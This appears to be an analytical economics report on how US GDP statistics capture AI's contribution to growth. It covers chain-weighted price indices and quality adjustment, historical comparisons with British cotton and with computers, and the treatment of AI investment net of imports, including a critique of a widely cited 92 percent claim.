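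Spending could also understate AI's value to its users. Many people use chatbots without paying, and paying customers may value the service at far more than its price. GDP leaves out most of the benefit beyond what people pay, so even a large estimate of AI's value to users might have little bearing on headline GDP growth.

### How chain-weighted GDP would treat the price collapse

If BEA accepted the 91 percent fall in AI's price and applied it in full, the effect on GDP would still depend on which year's prices served as weights. BEA illustrates the problem with fruit. In the first year, people buy 10 apples at 20 cents and 30 oranges at 10 cents, for a total of $5. In the second year, they buy 20 apples at 25 cents and 20 oranges at 20 cents. At the first year's prices, the second year's fruit is worth $6, so output grew by 20 percent. At the second year's prices, the first year's fruit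 is worth $8.50 and the second year's $9, so output grew by about 6 percent. The second figure is lower because oranges doubled in price, which gives the drop in orange sales more weight.

Since 1996, BEA has used a compromise named after the economist Irving Fisher. It multiplies the two growth factors, 1.20 and 1.059, and takes the square root, which gives growth of 12.7 percent for the fruit. For GDP, BEA does this for each pair of neighboring years, so the weights are never more than a year old, and multiplies the results together into a chain.

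For an economy with two sectors, let A be the factor by which AI's real output grows and R the factor for everything else. If AI's share of spending is s₀ in the old year and s₁ in the new year, then

- growth factor with old weights: L = s₀A + (1 − s₀)R
- growth factor with new weights: P = 1 ÷ [s₁/A + (1 − s₁)/R]
- chained growth factor: √(L × P)

For 2025, the shares are 0.350 and 0.815 percent, and A is about 27.6. We assume that the rest of the economy grows by 2.1 percent, the official rate for the whole economy. The result illustrates the method and is not an estimate of actual US growth.

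| Weights | Total growth | Extra growth from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 prices | 11.4% | 9.3 points |
| 2025 prices | 2.9% | 0.8 points |
| Fisher average | 7.1% | 5.0 points |

The size of the increase in AI output depends on which year's prices are used. At 2024 prices, output rose from $102 billion in 2024 to about $2.8 trillion in 2025, an increase of $2.7 trillion, or more than 9 percent of GDP. At 2025 prices, it rose from $9 billion to $251 billion, an increase of $242 billion, or 0.8 percent of GDP.

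With new weights, the extra growth from AI can't be much larger than AI's new share of spending. It would have stayed near 0.8 points even if AI's real output had grown a millionfold. Old weights set no such limit, so any exaggeration in the quality adjustment also exaggerates the result. If AI's price had fallen by 50 percent instead of 91, the Fisher average would give about 1 point of extra growth instead of 5.

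Revisions to GDP matter far less. Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, a data site's copy of newer quarterly figures, shows GDP about 0.3 percent higher in both years, which would change the 5 points by less than 0.02 of a point.

Korinek and McKelvey say that full quality adjustment would have raised US growth by at most 2 points in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. The same illustration gives 2.1 points for 2024, which is close to their bound, but 5.0 points for 2025, which is a point above it. Part of the difference is that the illustration counts all of AI's extra growth. If AI's prices had not fallen, its output would still have grown by 145 percent and added about 0.5 points in 2025, so quality adjustment accounts for about 4.5 points. Korinek and McKelvey also describe their bound as the effect of better intermediate inputs, whereas training new models is investment. Leaving training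 out reduces the figure to about 4.2 points for 2025 and 1.9 for 2024. They may have calculated the bound another way, but these two steps bring the illustration close to it.

### How far to trust the upper bound

The 4 points also depend on how often the weights change. If AI grew at a steady pace from 2024 to 2025, a chain with quarterly weights would give about 2.0 points of extra growth instead of 5.0, from the same prices and quantities. Continuously changing weights would give 1.8. The annual calculation is higher because half of it uses the old weights, which value the whole year's increase at prices that had become obsolete within months. This hardly matters for most products, since their prices change little within a year. For a product whose price falls by 91 percent, the choice between annual and quarterly links matters more than most of the economic assumptions. BEA calculates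 quarterly changes with quarterly weights, but then adjusts them to agree with the annual figures.

A more serious reservation is that better AI may not help its customers produce more. Suppose the AI service that the law firm buys for $100 improves 16-fold at the same price, but the firm does the same legal work as before. A full quality adjustment greatly raises the AI company's real output. But the law firm now uses far more real input to do the same work, so its real value added falls by the same amount and total real GDP doesn't change. GDP rises only if the better AI lets the firm do more or better legal work and the statisticians record it. Korinek and McKelvey call their figures an upper bound because they apply only if the quality gains in AI pass directly into final output. They add that nobody understands well how much final output a given amount of AI produces.

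Together, these considerations make 4 percentage points of hidden growth in 2025 very unlikely. Even 1 percentage point would require firms to have turned a good part of the measured quality gains into additional goods and services that the official figures missed.

Real AI GDP also overstates the size of the AI sector. Korinek and McKelvey put it at $31.2 trillion for 2025 in 2023 prices, more than the whole of American GDP that year, but nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. BEA warns about the same problem with its own figures for computers. For products with fast growth and sharply falling prices, BEA recommends calculating shares from current dollars, because real dollar amounts overstate their importance. In current dollars, AI made up 0.8 percent of the economy.

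### Whether GDP has missed a boom before

Korinek and McKelvey compare AI to semiconductors. For decades, each generation of chips did the same work far more cheaply than the last. Real output rose enormously, but chipmakers' share of GDP stayed modest and fairly stable because falling prices offset most of the growth in output, as in the lower rows of the first table. They add that official price indexes still understated how fast chip prices fell, according to later research by Byrne, Oliner and Sichel.

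The comparison holds only in part, because AI's share of GDP has not been stable. It rose more than fivefold from 2023 to 2025 on Korinek and McKelvey's figures, so falling prices have slowed its rise without stopping it. They write that nominal revenue grows "only moderately", but its growth rate of 145 percent a year is moderate only in comparison with 2,660 percent.

Economists had a similar argument about the productivity slowdown of the mid-2000s, which began in the United States and other rich countries just as people started to spend much of their time on free digital services. Productivity may not have slowed, and the statistics may have missed what the new technology produced. There were good reasons to suspect this. Hausman, for example, found in 1999 that the official price index for telecommunications had overstated inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because it left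 out mobile phone service.

But Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) and Syverson (2017), both of which Korinek and McKelvey cite, concluded that the errors were real and too small to account for the slowdown. The errors also didn't match the pattern of which countries had slowed down. A large error for one product can have little effect on the economy-wide total, because the total weights it by that product's share.

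Korinek and McKelvey accept this conclusion and don't claim that errors in measuring AI materially affect today's headline figures. Their argument is about the future. Better chips and free online services were useful only together with people's work and attention, which limited how much they could add to the economy. AI might instead replace human labor. Customers would then compare a model's price with the wage of the person who would otherwise do the work, rather than with the price of last year's model. AI's price could fall more slowly or even rise, and its real growth would show up in spending.

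In the identity, this means the relative price term shrinks toward zero and the nominal gap widens toward the real gap. But the nominal gap can't widen all the way to the real gap of 2025. At a nominal gap of 3.30, AI would go from 0.8 percent of the economy to half of it in about a year and a half, and customers would have to multiply their spending 27-fold each year. Well before that, either the price would start falling again or measured output would grow far more slowly. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect AI's share to grow faster if AI replaces labor, but the 2,660 percent figure is almost no help in estimating how much faster. The figure also doesn't show that AI has begun to replace labor, since AI's quality-adjusted price would fall just as quickly if AI only made human workers more productive.

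### When the price of computers rises

*Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) reports that the prices of computers and related equipment, one part of AI's costs, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026, after falling for decades until the AI boom. Baker attributes the rise to demand for chips and related technology.

Rainey gives real growth of 37.4 percent for investment in the same equipment, also at an annual rate. Multiplying 1.374 by 1.131 gives nominal growth of about 55 percent. If prices had instead fallen at a rate of 10 percent, as consumer prices for computers did on average from 2005 to 2018, the same real growth would have meant nominal growth of about 24 percent. Spending on this equipment therefore grew more than twice as fast as it would have with prices falling at that rate. The price increase added nothing to real growth,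 but it raised the equipment's weight in GDP, so any further real growth in the following quarters will contribute more to GDP growth. Much of the equipment is imported, which offsets part of this effect.

These figures come from the first estimate for the quarter, and the price increase may turn out smaller. BEA later lowered its estimate of the price increase for everything Americans buy from 3.0 to 2.7 percent but left its estimate for consumer prices unchanged. The revision must therefore have come from investment goods or government purchases, possibly including computers.

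Rising computer prices also affect estimates like Korinek and McKelvey's. They hold the hourly rental price of each type of chip constant. If rents rise along with equipment prices, their method will understate how much the country spends on AI computing, and so AI's nominal growth. They expect rising computer prices and the rapid spread of AI tools among businesses to weaken the effect of falling AI prices.

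Still, more expensive hardware is far from enough to raise the price of AI of a given quality. If the price of raw computing had risen by 13 percent in 2025 instead of falling by 23 percent, and algorithms had improved as fast as they did, the price of inference would have fallen by about 91 percent instead of 94. Nearly all of the decline comes from models that need less computing for the same performance. AI's relative price will therefore probably keep falling quickly until that progress slows or companies can charge much more than their computing costs.

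## How did earlier fast-growing sectors show up in total output?

During the British Industrial Revolution, usually dated from about 1760 to 1830, manufacturers mechanized cotton spinning and inventors filed patents at an unprecedented rate, yet recent estimates show little acceleration in the economy as a whole. In the 1970s and 1980s, American companies invested heavily in computers, but for years economists could not find the effect in the growth figures. Cotton and computers each made up a small share of the economy, which explains much of both delays, though neither sector grew nearly as fast as AI has since 2023.

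### A tenth of the British economy

In *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, Mokyr divides the British economy into two sectors. The modern sector consisted of cotton, iron, engineering, heavy chemicals, mining and parts of transport and consumer goods. The traditional sector included farming, building and trades such as baking and shoemaking, and probably made up close to 90 percent of the economy in 1760. In Mokyr's numerical example, the modern sector starts at 10 percent of output and grows by 4 percent a year, while the traditional sector grows by 1 percent. Total output therefore initially grows by 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 percent a year. The table shows the example over a century.

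| Years from start | Modern sector's share | Total growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 13% | 1.39% |
| 30 | 21% | 1.6% |
| 50 | 33% | 2.0% |
| 74 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 69% | 3.1% |

In a two-sector example where the modern sector grows three percentage points a year faster than the rest of the economy, total growth rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point over ten years. The modern sector takes fifty years to add a full point, because it must first grow to a third of the economy. If the example starts in 1760, the two sectors are the same size in 1834. Mokyr thinks these numbers fit the historical record rather well, and finds it hardly surprising that Britain did not feel the effects throughout its economy until 1830 or 1840.

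Growth speeds up in both the example and the British record, but Britain's stayed slow for longer and then rose more sharply. With a start in 1760, the example gives average total growth of about 1.5 percent a year for 1760–1800, 2.1 percent for 1800–1830 and 2.9 percent for 1830–1870. According to the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose figures Mokyr reports, income per head grew by 0.17, 0.52 and 1.98 percent a year in the same periods. The levels aren't comparable because the example ignores population growth, but the increases between periods are roughly comparable if population growth was fairly steady. Growth rises by 0.6 and then 0.8 percentage points in the example, and by 0.35 and then almost 1.5 points in Crafts's figures.

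One likely reason is that the new techniques also sped up growth in the traditional sector. Mokyr notes that better transport let builders ship bricks across the country, and gas lighting let craftsmen work longer hours. Over time, parts of the traditional sector adopted the techniques themselves. An example with two fixed growth rates leaves out these effects, so it understates growth once the techniques have spread.

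The early acceleration was concentrated in a few industries. Cotton output grew by 1.4 percent a year from 1700 to 1760 and by 7.6 percent from 1760 to 1800, while iron's growth rate rose from 0.6 to 4.1 percent. But linen's growth rate rose only from 1.25 to 1.44 percent, and leather's from 0.25 to 0.57 percent. Even cotton output took more than nine years to double at its new pace, and the industry's growth later slowed. British mills' consumption of raw cotton grew by 10.8 percent a year between 1780 and 1800, but by only 5.4 percent over the next forty years.

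### The weight of cotton

Historians once thought that total growth was faster. In the 1960s, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that income per head grew by 0.52 percent a year in 1760–1800 and by 1.61 percent in 1800–1830. In the 1980s, Crafts and Knick Harley reworked much of the same evidence and estimated far lower growth. Mokyr's comparison of the estimates, in percent a year, also includes an older industrial index by Walther Hoffmann and a later challenge by Javier Cuenca.

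| Estimate | 1760–1800 | 1800–1830 |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head, Deane and Cole | 0.52 | 1.61 |
| Income per head, Crafts | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Industrial output, Hoffmann | 2.45 | 2.70 |
| Industrial output, Deane and Cole | 1.24 | 4.4 |
| Industrial output, Harley | 1.6 (1770–1815) | 3.2 (1815–1841) |
| Industrial output, Crafts | 1.96 | 3.0 |
| Industrial output, Cuenca | 2.61 (1770–1801) | 3.18 |

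Much of the disagreement over industrial output concerns how much weight to give cotton. Suppose cotton grew by 7.57 percent a year for forty years and all other industries grew by 1 percent. If cotton started at 1 percent of industrial output, total industrial output grew by 1.3 percent a year. If cotton started at 5 percent, the total grew by 2.1 percent a year, and if it started at 10 percent, by 2.9 percent. Two historians could therefore agree on the growth rate of every industry and still disagree by a factor of two about the growth rate of total industrial output.

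Harley argued that earlier scholars had given the fast industries too much weight. Hoffmann, for example, had no data for many industries and assumed they grew at the average rate of the ones he could measure. That effectively doubled the weight of cotton and iron, from about 6 percent each to 12. In 1992, Crafts and Harley lowered their estimate of industrial growth in the late eighteenth century further, to 1.27 percent a year.

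Cuenca objected that Crafts and Harley had used the wrong prices. He thought cotton prices fell quickly after 1770, so the real output of cotton must have grown faster than they believed. Crafts and Harley disputed his price series and replied that his figures made cotton a far larger part of industry in 1770 than anyone had supposed. A higher price in 1770 makes that year's cotton worth more, which raises cotton's starting share. Statisticians face the same problem with prices when they measure AI's real output.

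The choice of estimate matters more for living standards than for the timing of the acceleration. Mokyr reports that even Cuenca's revision would raise GDP growth between 1760 and 1801 only from about 1 percent a year to 1.4 percent. Over forty years, the economy would have grown by 49 percent on the first estimate and 75 percent on the second. The population grew by about 40 percent in the same period, so income per head would have risen by about 6 percent or 25 percent, respectively. Neither estimate implies a sudden jump in total growth.

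In 1992, Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson made the broader objection that Crafts and Harley had guessed at the growth of industries and services for which few records survive, and that the line between a modern and a traditional sector was artificial. Mokyr accepts part of this. Papermaking mechanized without growing quickly, for example, and clockmakers adopted important new techniques in traditionally organized workshops. But he answers that the total still moves gradually in principle, even with such overlaps. Crafts and Harley never denied that there was an industrial revolution. They thought innovation changed the structure of the economy well before it had much effect on total growth.

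Peter Temin argued that if only cotton, iron and a few other industries had become more productive, Britain should have exported their products and imported most other manufactures. But Britain also exported linen, glass, pottery, buttons, soap, candles and paper, which suggests that productivity rose in many industries. Crafts and Harley replied with a model in which a growing population and limited farmland forced Britain to import food and pay for it with many kinds of manufactured goods. Their model shows that these exports are compatible with productivity growth in only a few industries, but it doesn't rule out Temin's explanation.

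If Temin is right and the estimates of total growth are also roughly right, then the progressive part of the economy was larger than a tenth but outgrew the rest by a smaller margin. The two-sector example would need different numbers, but total output would still have grown slowly. Berg and Hudson's doubts about the unrecorded industries are more damaging because they concern the estimates of total growth.

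### When is a sudden change impossible?

According to Mokyr, the two-sector model implies that "abrupt changes in the economy as a whole are a mathematical impossibility", because the modern sector starts so small.

This is true for the gap in his example. If a tenth of the economy had suddenly started growing by 4 percent a year instead of 1, total growth would have risen by 0.3 points, and further increases would have taken decades. But they would have been slow because the gap is only three points. Total growth is a weighted average of sector growth rates, so it can change as fast as those rates and the sectors' shares do.

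If the modern sector starts at a tenth of the economy and doubles every year while the rest grows by 2 percent, total output grows by 11.8 percent in the first year. To reach half the economy, the sector must grow ninefold relative to the rest, from 1/9 of its size to equal size, which takes ln 9 ÷ ln(2/1.02) = 3.3 years. Total output is then growing by 51 percent a year. In Mokyr's example, the same change in shares takes 74 years and raises total growth by 1.2 percentage points.

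In an intermediate case, if the whole modern sector had started at a tenth of the economy and grown at cotton's actual rate of 7.57 percent a year while everything else grew by 1 percent, it would have reached half the economy in about 35 years. Total growth would have risen from 1.7 to 4.3 percent, a change people would have noticed within a working life. Britain's transition was slower largely because few industries grew as fast as cotton, which is also why historians argue so much about cotton's weight.

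A weighted average can also change suddenly when many sectors speed up or slow down together, as in recessions and recoveries. The recent swings in quarterly US growth, for example, required no large change in the sectors' shares. So Mokyr's claim is correct for a small sector with a modest lead, as in the British case, but not for every two-sector economy.

### Computers and the missing productivity

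The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett 1998) reports that American output per hour grew by 2.9 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 and by only 1.1 percent a year afterward, even as businesses bought more and more computers.

Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, used growth accounting to measure how big the puzzle was. This method divides output growth among the inputs that produce it. Each input's contribution is its growth rate times its share of total income, and the growth that no input accounts for is called multifactor productivity. For computers, the share is the part of business income they earn as equipment for the companies that use them, whoever made the machines, which is different from the AI sector's share of GDP.

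Companies were adding computers very quickly, but computers' share of capital and income was too small for this to add much to output growth. Triplett reproduces Oliner and Sichel's estimates for 1993, when computing equipment made up 2.0 percent of the capital stock and earned 0.9 percent of income. It had contributed 0.09 percentage points a year to growth in the 1970s, when output grew by 3.4 percent a year, and 0.21 points a year from 1980 to 1992, when output grew by 2.3 percent a year.

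Oliner and Sichel checked whether a wider definition of computing would change the result. Counting all information-processing equipment, such as telephone systems and photocopiers, raised the contribution for 1980–1992 to 0.35 points. Counting computers together with software and the people who worked with them gave 0.40 points for 1987–1993. They also allowed for computers earning a higher return than other equipment, as some economists believed, which raised the contribution of hardware to 0.3 or 0.4 points. None of these contributions comes close to offsetting the 1.8-point decline in productivity growth after 1973.

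Some economists suspected that the official price index for computers fell too fast. If so, the real stock of computers grew more slowly than the statistics showed, and its contribution to growth was even smaller. Triplett raised a more important reservation, that growth accounting explains why output did not grow faster, while Solow was probably asking about multifactor productivity. Oliner and Sichel showed that computers as equipment could not have added much to growth, but their calculation leaves open whether computers would eventually make companies more efficient in ways that the income share does not capture.

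Triplett also questions the impression that innovation was speeding up. The number of products in an average American grocery store roughly doubled between 1972 and 1994, from 9,000 to 19,000, but it had roughly quadrupled in the previous 24 years, from 2,200 in 1948. Stores added more products in the later period, but the percentage increase was smaller. The growth rate rises only if new things arrive at an increasing percentage rate. Someone who judged the economy by the number of new computers and programs could easily have expected a boom that the percentages did not support.

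### What ended the wait

The boom had arrived by the late 1990s, and Oliner and Sichel (2000) repeated their calculation with newer data in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*. The growth rates in the table are annual and continuously compounded, and they cover American businesses outside farming.

| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware's share of income | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
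| Growth of the hardware stock | 31.4% | 17.5% | 36.0% |
| Hardware's contribution to growth (points) | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Growth of output | 3.1% | 2.8% | 4.9% |

Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000), in *Raising the Speed Limit*, found a similar pattern over a longer period. They estimated that hardware contributed 0.09 percentage points a year to output growth from 1959 to 1973, about 0.2 points over the next two decades, and 0.46 points from 1995 to 1998. Their figure for the late 1990s is lower than Oliner and Sichel's partly because Jorgenson and Stiroh use a broader measure of output, which includes the value of living in one's own home.

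The wait therefore lasted more than 35 years counting from the start of Jorgenson and Stiroh's data, or about eight counting from Solow's remark. Even then, hardware alone contributed well under one percentage point. In Oliner and Sichel's figures, the total contribution passed one point only with software and communication equipment included, reaching 1.08 points a year for 1996–1999.

Most of the increase came from faster growth of the hardware stock, and only a small part came from hardware's rising share of income. If the share had risen from 1.4 to 1.8 percent while the stock kept growing by 17.5 percent, hardware's contribution would have been about 0.3 points. If the share had stayed at 1.4 percent while the stock's growth rose to 36 percent, it would have been about 0.5 points. Jorgenson and Stiroh attribute the faster growth to computer prices, which fell by about 15 percent a year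 from 1990 to 1995 and by almost 28 percent a year from 1995 to 1998. Companies responded by buying far more computers.

The history of computer hardware differs from the examples in which a sector keeps one pace until its share is large enough to matter. From 1974 to 1990, the real stock of hardware outgrew business output by about 28 points a year. With stable relative prices and returns, that gap would have doubled the odds (hardware's share divided by the remaining share) every two and a half years. But hardware's average share took about fifteen years to rise from 1.0 to 1.8 percent, because falling prices offset most of the growth in quantity. A forecaster in 1990 who knew the share and the growth rate could have explained why computers had contributed so little, but could not have predicted from those numbers that the contribution would pick up after 1995.

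The industry that made computers also contributed to growth. As manufacturers produced better machines from the same labor and capital, total productivity rose even if the buyers' efficiency did not change. Oliner and Sichel estimate that progress in making computers and the chips inside them added 0.21 percentage points a year to growth in 1991–1995 and 0.47 points in 1996–1999. Computer makers produced only about 1.3 percent of business output in the later period. Together, the use and production of information technology accounted for about two thirds of the one-point increase in yearly productivity growth.

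Other economists disagreed, even though the boom was already visible. Robert Gordon argued in 1999 that improvements in computer production explained the entire rise in the underlying trend and that most of the remaining growth was cyclical. Later that year, BEA revised the national accounts, and his updated figures allowed for other causes. Estimates of how much using computer hardware added to growth varied even more. Karl Whelan, who assumed that old computers stay fully productive until companies discard them, estimated 0.82 points a year for 1996–1998. Michael Kiley subtracted the output lost to disruption when companies install new machines and got −0.27 points for 1985–1998. How much of the rise in growth came from computers depended on assumptions that economists could not test with the growth figures.

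Jorgenson and Stiroh found little evidence that computers made the industries using them more productive beyond the direct effect of having more equipment. Finance and other services invested heavily in computers, but their productivity lagged, perhaps partly because their output is hard to measure. Jorgenson and Stiroh warned that continued growth depended on further technical progress in the industries that made the equipment, and the internet industry's growth did slow after 2000.

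### World output as a sum of exponentials

Neither of the two cases, Britain and computers, involves a sector that doubled every year. The arithmetic can also be tested against a much longer but far less reliable record. Hanson fits a sum of four exponentials, all present from the start, to 54 estimates of world output.

| Component | Doubling time | Became the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million B.C. |
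| Farming | 860 years | 4700 B.C. |
| No clear interpretation | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

The sum's average error is 1.8 percent by Hanson's measure, compared with 10 percent for a simple hyperbola, a curve on which growth keeps accelerating until output becomes infinite on a definite date. Using only data up to 1900, the sum predicted that world output would grow 35-fold over the following century, and it actually grew 37-fold. A version in which the components are imperfect substitutes predicted only 22-fold growth. The industrial component was not yet the largest in 1900, so its growth was apparently detectable before it dominated the total. However, this is a single prediction, and Hanson chose the form of the model knowing how output had grown in the twentieth century.

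Some independent evidence also supports the idea of a fast sector growing inside a slow economy. Farming populations seem to have grown exponentially for several thousand years before farming became the largest part of the economy.

But the components don't all correspond to real sectors. Hanson cannot easily say what the one with the 58-year doubling time represents, and suspects it only serves to make the transition from farming to industry gradual enough. A fit with three components is visibly much worse. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that the model puts the beginnings of every later economic revolution among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. This can't be literally true, because a sector that doubles every 15 years would have been about 10²⁰ times smaller a thousand years before 1903, too small to be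 any real economic activity. Industry must have started at some point, but we can't learn when or why from the fit.

The early data are also thin. Hanson's first two points are a population of about ten thousand people in two million B.C. and about half a million in 750,000 B.C. These alone imply a doubling time of about 220,000 years, so the hunting component is mostly based on two guesses. Output in most later periods is also inferred from population.

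A good fit also doesn't establish that growth accelerated because faster sectors gained share. Roodman models much the same history without separate sectors. In his model, a larger economy grows faster, perhaps because more people produce more ideas for others to copy, and random shocks cause output to deviate from its expected path. In his preferred estimate, a doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent, and most of the historical data fall close to the middle of the range that the model predicts. The model also implies that output will become infinite, with a median date of 2047, though Roodman does not take this literally. Economic historians need evidence about actual industries to choose between the two mechanisms, since both can describe the same record.

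Hanson also uses the past transitions to estimate the next one. If the next increase in speed resembled an earlier one, the new doubling time would be 0.05 years (about 18 days), 0.1 years, 1 year or 4 years, depending on which of the four cases it resembled. One of the corresponding transition dates, 1963, had passed decades before he wrote. The sum includes only growth that lasted long enough to dominate the world economy. It has no component for fast sectors that stalled, so a forecaster cannot use the fit to estimate how often a sector that doubles quickly goes on to raise total growth.

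## How much of AI do the US accounts show today?

Economists measuring cotton or computers knew which industry to look for in the national accounts, but AI is spread across BEA categories that also include much business unrelated to AI. Every estimate of AI's share of GDP therefore starts with a choice of which categories to count.

### Where AI enters GDP

Measured by spending, GDP is consumption plus investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) of the Bank of Italy, follows computing from the data center to its final buyer. An hour of computing can count under almost any of these headings, depending on who pays for it.

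| Purchase | Buyer | Entry in GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Data center, servers, software | Cloud company | Investment, minus any imports |
| Computing to train a new model | AI company | Investment (research and development) |
| Chatbot subscription | Household | Consumption |
| Chatbot subscription | Business | None of its own (intermediate input) |
| Computing for the military's own models | Government | Government spending |
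| Use of a data center in the US | Foreign company | Exports |

Training enters as investment only if the AI company records it as research in its own books.

If a household buys an AI subscription for $240 a year, consumption rises by $240. If an insurance broker buys it, the purchase can affect GDP only through the broker's own sales, as with the law firm earlier. Nominal GDP rises by $240 if the broker charges its clients $240 more for the same service, but real GDP doesn't. If the subscription instead lets the broker take on new clients who pay $1,000, real GDP rises by about $1,000. BEA records all of that as insurance brokerage, so the accounts don't show that AI contributed.

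When a US cloud company buys a server from abroad for $50,000, investment and imports both rise by $50,000, so GDP doesn't change. Only the American work of building the data hall, wiring it and installing the server adds to GDP. BEA subtracts the import only to remove foreign production that it has counted as investment.

However, part of that $50,000 may be American. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) gives an example in which Nvidia designs the server's chip in the United States, pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make it and sells it for $40,000 to a foreign server maker, which sells the finished server for $50,000. Nvidia has added $30,000 of value. But the chip never crosses the US border on its way to the server maker, so customs officials record no export, and no foreign company pays Nvidia separately for the design.

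| | What BEA records | With Nvidia's part included |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports | 0 | +$30,000 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Effect on GDP | 0 | +$30,000 |

Epoch AI searched every export category where the missing $30,000 might plausibly be but did not find it. When asked, BEA replied that customs documents don't contain the information. Using Nvidia's US profits as a stand-in for the missing value, Epoch AI estimates that official growth over the past year was about 0.3 percentage points too low. The income side of the accounts includes those profits but has its own errors, such as income that people hide from the tax authorities. In early 2026, its total was 0.9 percent below the spending side's, so switching to it would not resolve the uncertainty.

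### What the investment figures add up to

Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, put investment in computing infrastructure at about 1.5 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from an average of 0.7 percent from 2015 to 2022. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* now gives the first-quarter figure as 1.4 percent. The part due to AI is about 0.8 percent of GDP. Epoch AI estimates this by extending the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending to the present, attributing all spending above the trend to AI, and adding data center construction and networking equipment.

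That method gives too high an estimate if businesses have bought more ordinary computers than the old trend implied, and too low an estimate if they have cut back on them to pay for AI. The method is still safer than adding up the capital spending that technology companies report. Amazon is the largest spender, but servers and networking gear made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025, according to *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026). Much of the rest is for warehouses and deliveries.

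All of these shares include imports, and for computers the imports are nearly as large as the investment. American companies now invest roughly $400 billion a year in computing equipment, almost three times the 2023 level, and Epoch AI finds that net imports of this equipment have risen at almost the same pace. AI-related products made up 23 percent of all US imports in 2025, up from 15 percent in 2023, according to research cited in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

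To estimate what is left after imports, Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve multiply each category's share of GDP by its growth rate and do the same for trade in computers and parts. The trade figures don't separate data center servers from student laptops, so the team scales them down using capital goods' share of all trade in capital and consumer goods, an adjustment they acknowledge is rough. The table compares their results, as reported in the press, with those of Carpinelli and colleagues. Contributions are in percentage points at annual rates.

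| Quarter | Contribution before imports | Contribution after imports |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | above 1 | almost 0.3 |
| 2025, second | – | 0.6 |
| 2025, third | – | 0.2 |
| Late 2025 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| 2026, first | about 1.2 | 0.73 |

The first three rows are from Carpinelli and colleagues, who count all information technology, including software. The last two are the Federal Reserve economists' figures, which also cover data centers and power facilities. The late-2025 figures come from Harici, a Turkish news site. For early 2026, Axios reports the 0.73 points and a 0.45-point drag from net imports of computers, which together imply the 1.2.

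The right-hand column averages about 0.4 points. Adding the 0.3 points that BEA misses from Nvidia brings it to roughly 0.7. AI investment has therefore been a substantial part of American growth, but it has contributed less than one percentage point, even under a definition that includes much non-AI spending.

The same pattern looks more extreme in the third quarter of 2026. Menzie Chinn, in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), splits the quarter's growth into investment in computers and software, imports of computers and semiconductors, and everything else. The investment added about as much to growth as the imports subtracted, so on this split the AI buildout added close to nothing to the quarter's 4.3 percent growth rate.

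"Close to nothing" is probably too low, because Chinn leaves out the construction of data centers and power stations, which is mostly domestic work. He also uses all imports of computers and chips, although some are exported again. Epoch AI describes how companies bring foreign-made chips into the United States, send them to countries such as Mexico for assembly into servers, and import the servers at a much higher price. Computer imports reached an annual rate of nearly $600 billion in 2026, but exports had passed $150 billion, and most of the growth in those exports came from such round trips.

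Imports of AI equipment don't in themselves lower GDP, because BEA subtracts them as imports but also adds them to investment or inventories. An article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), reports an analysts' estimate that these imports took about 1.5 points off third-quarter growth, and says that investment in AI is so far holding growth back. This counts only the subtraction. Had nobody imported the equipment, the 1.5 points would also have disappeared from investment or inventories. The article does identify a reason why the quarter was unusual: importers were hurrying to get ahead of a 15 percent tariff on polysilicon products that was due to begin on December 4.

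### The 92 percent claim

The best-known statistic about AI and growth comes from the Harvard economist Jason Furman. He posted on September 27, 2025, that investment in information-processing equipment and software was only 4 percent of US GDP in the first half of that year but accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth. He calculated that without those categories, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 percent. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported the post, and versions of it soon circulated as evidence that AI alone was keeping the US economy going.

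The arithmetic can be reconstructed from BEA's figures at the time. GDP shrank at a rate of 0.6 percent in the first quarter and grew at 3.8 percent in the second, for average growth of 1.6 percent. Subtracting 92 percent of that, or almost 1.5 points, leaves 0.1 percent.

Consumer spending contributed 0.4 and 1.7 points in the two quarters, according to Carpinelli and colleagues, which is about two thirds of growth by the same method. That share and technology investment's 92 percent add up to nearly 160 percent, which is possible because other items, above all imports, were negative. A share of growth also depends heavily on how much growth there was. The same investment would have accounted for about half of growth if the economy had grown by 3 percent, and almost 300 percent if it had grown by 0.5 percent. BEA has since revised growth in the two quarters to 0.1 and 4 percent, as Brown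 shows. If the revision left technology investment unchanged, Furman's 92 percent would now be about 71.

The larger problem is that the calculation removes the investment but still subtracts the imports. Without the investment, American companies would not have imported the servers. Other estimates for the same half-year show how much difference this makes.

| What the estimate counts | Points of growth | Share of growth |
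|---|---|---|
| Technology investment, imports ignored (Furman) | 1.5 | 92% |
| AI-related spending (Pantheon Macroeconomics) | 0.5 | 45% |
| Value added of technology industries (Carpinelli and colleagues) | 0.6 | about 40% |
| Technology investment after imports (Carpinelli and colleagues) | 0.45 | about 30% |

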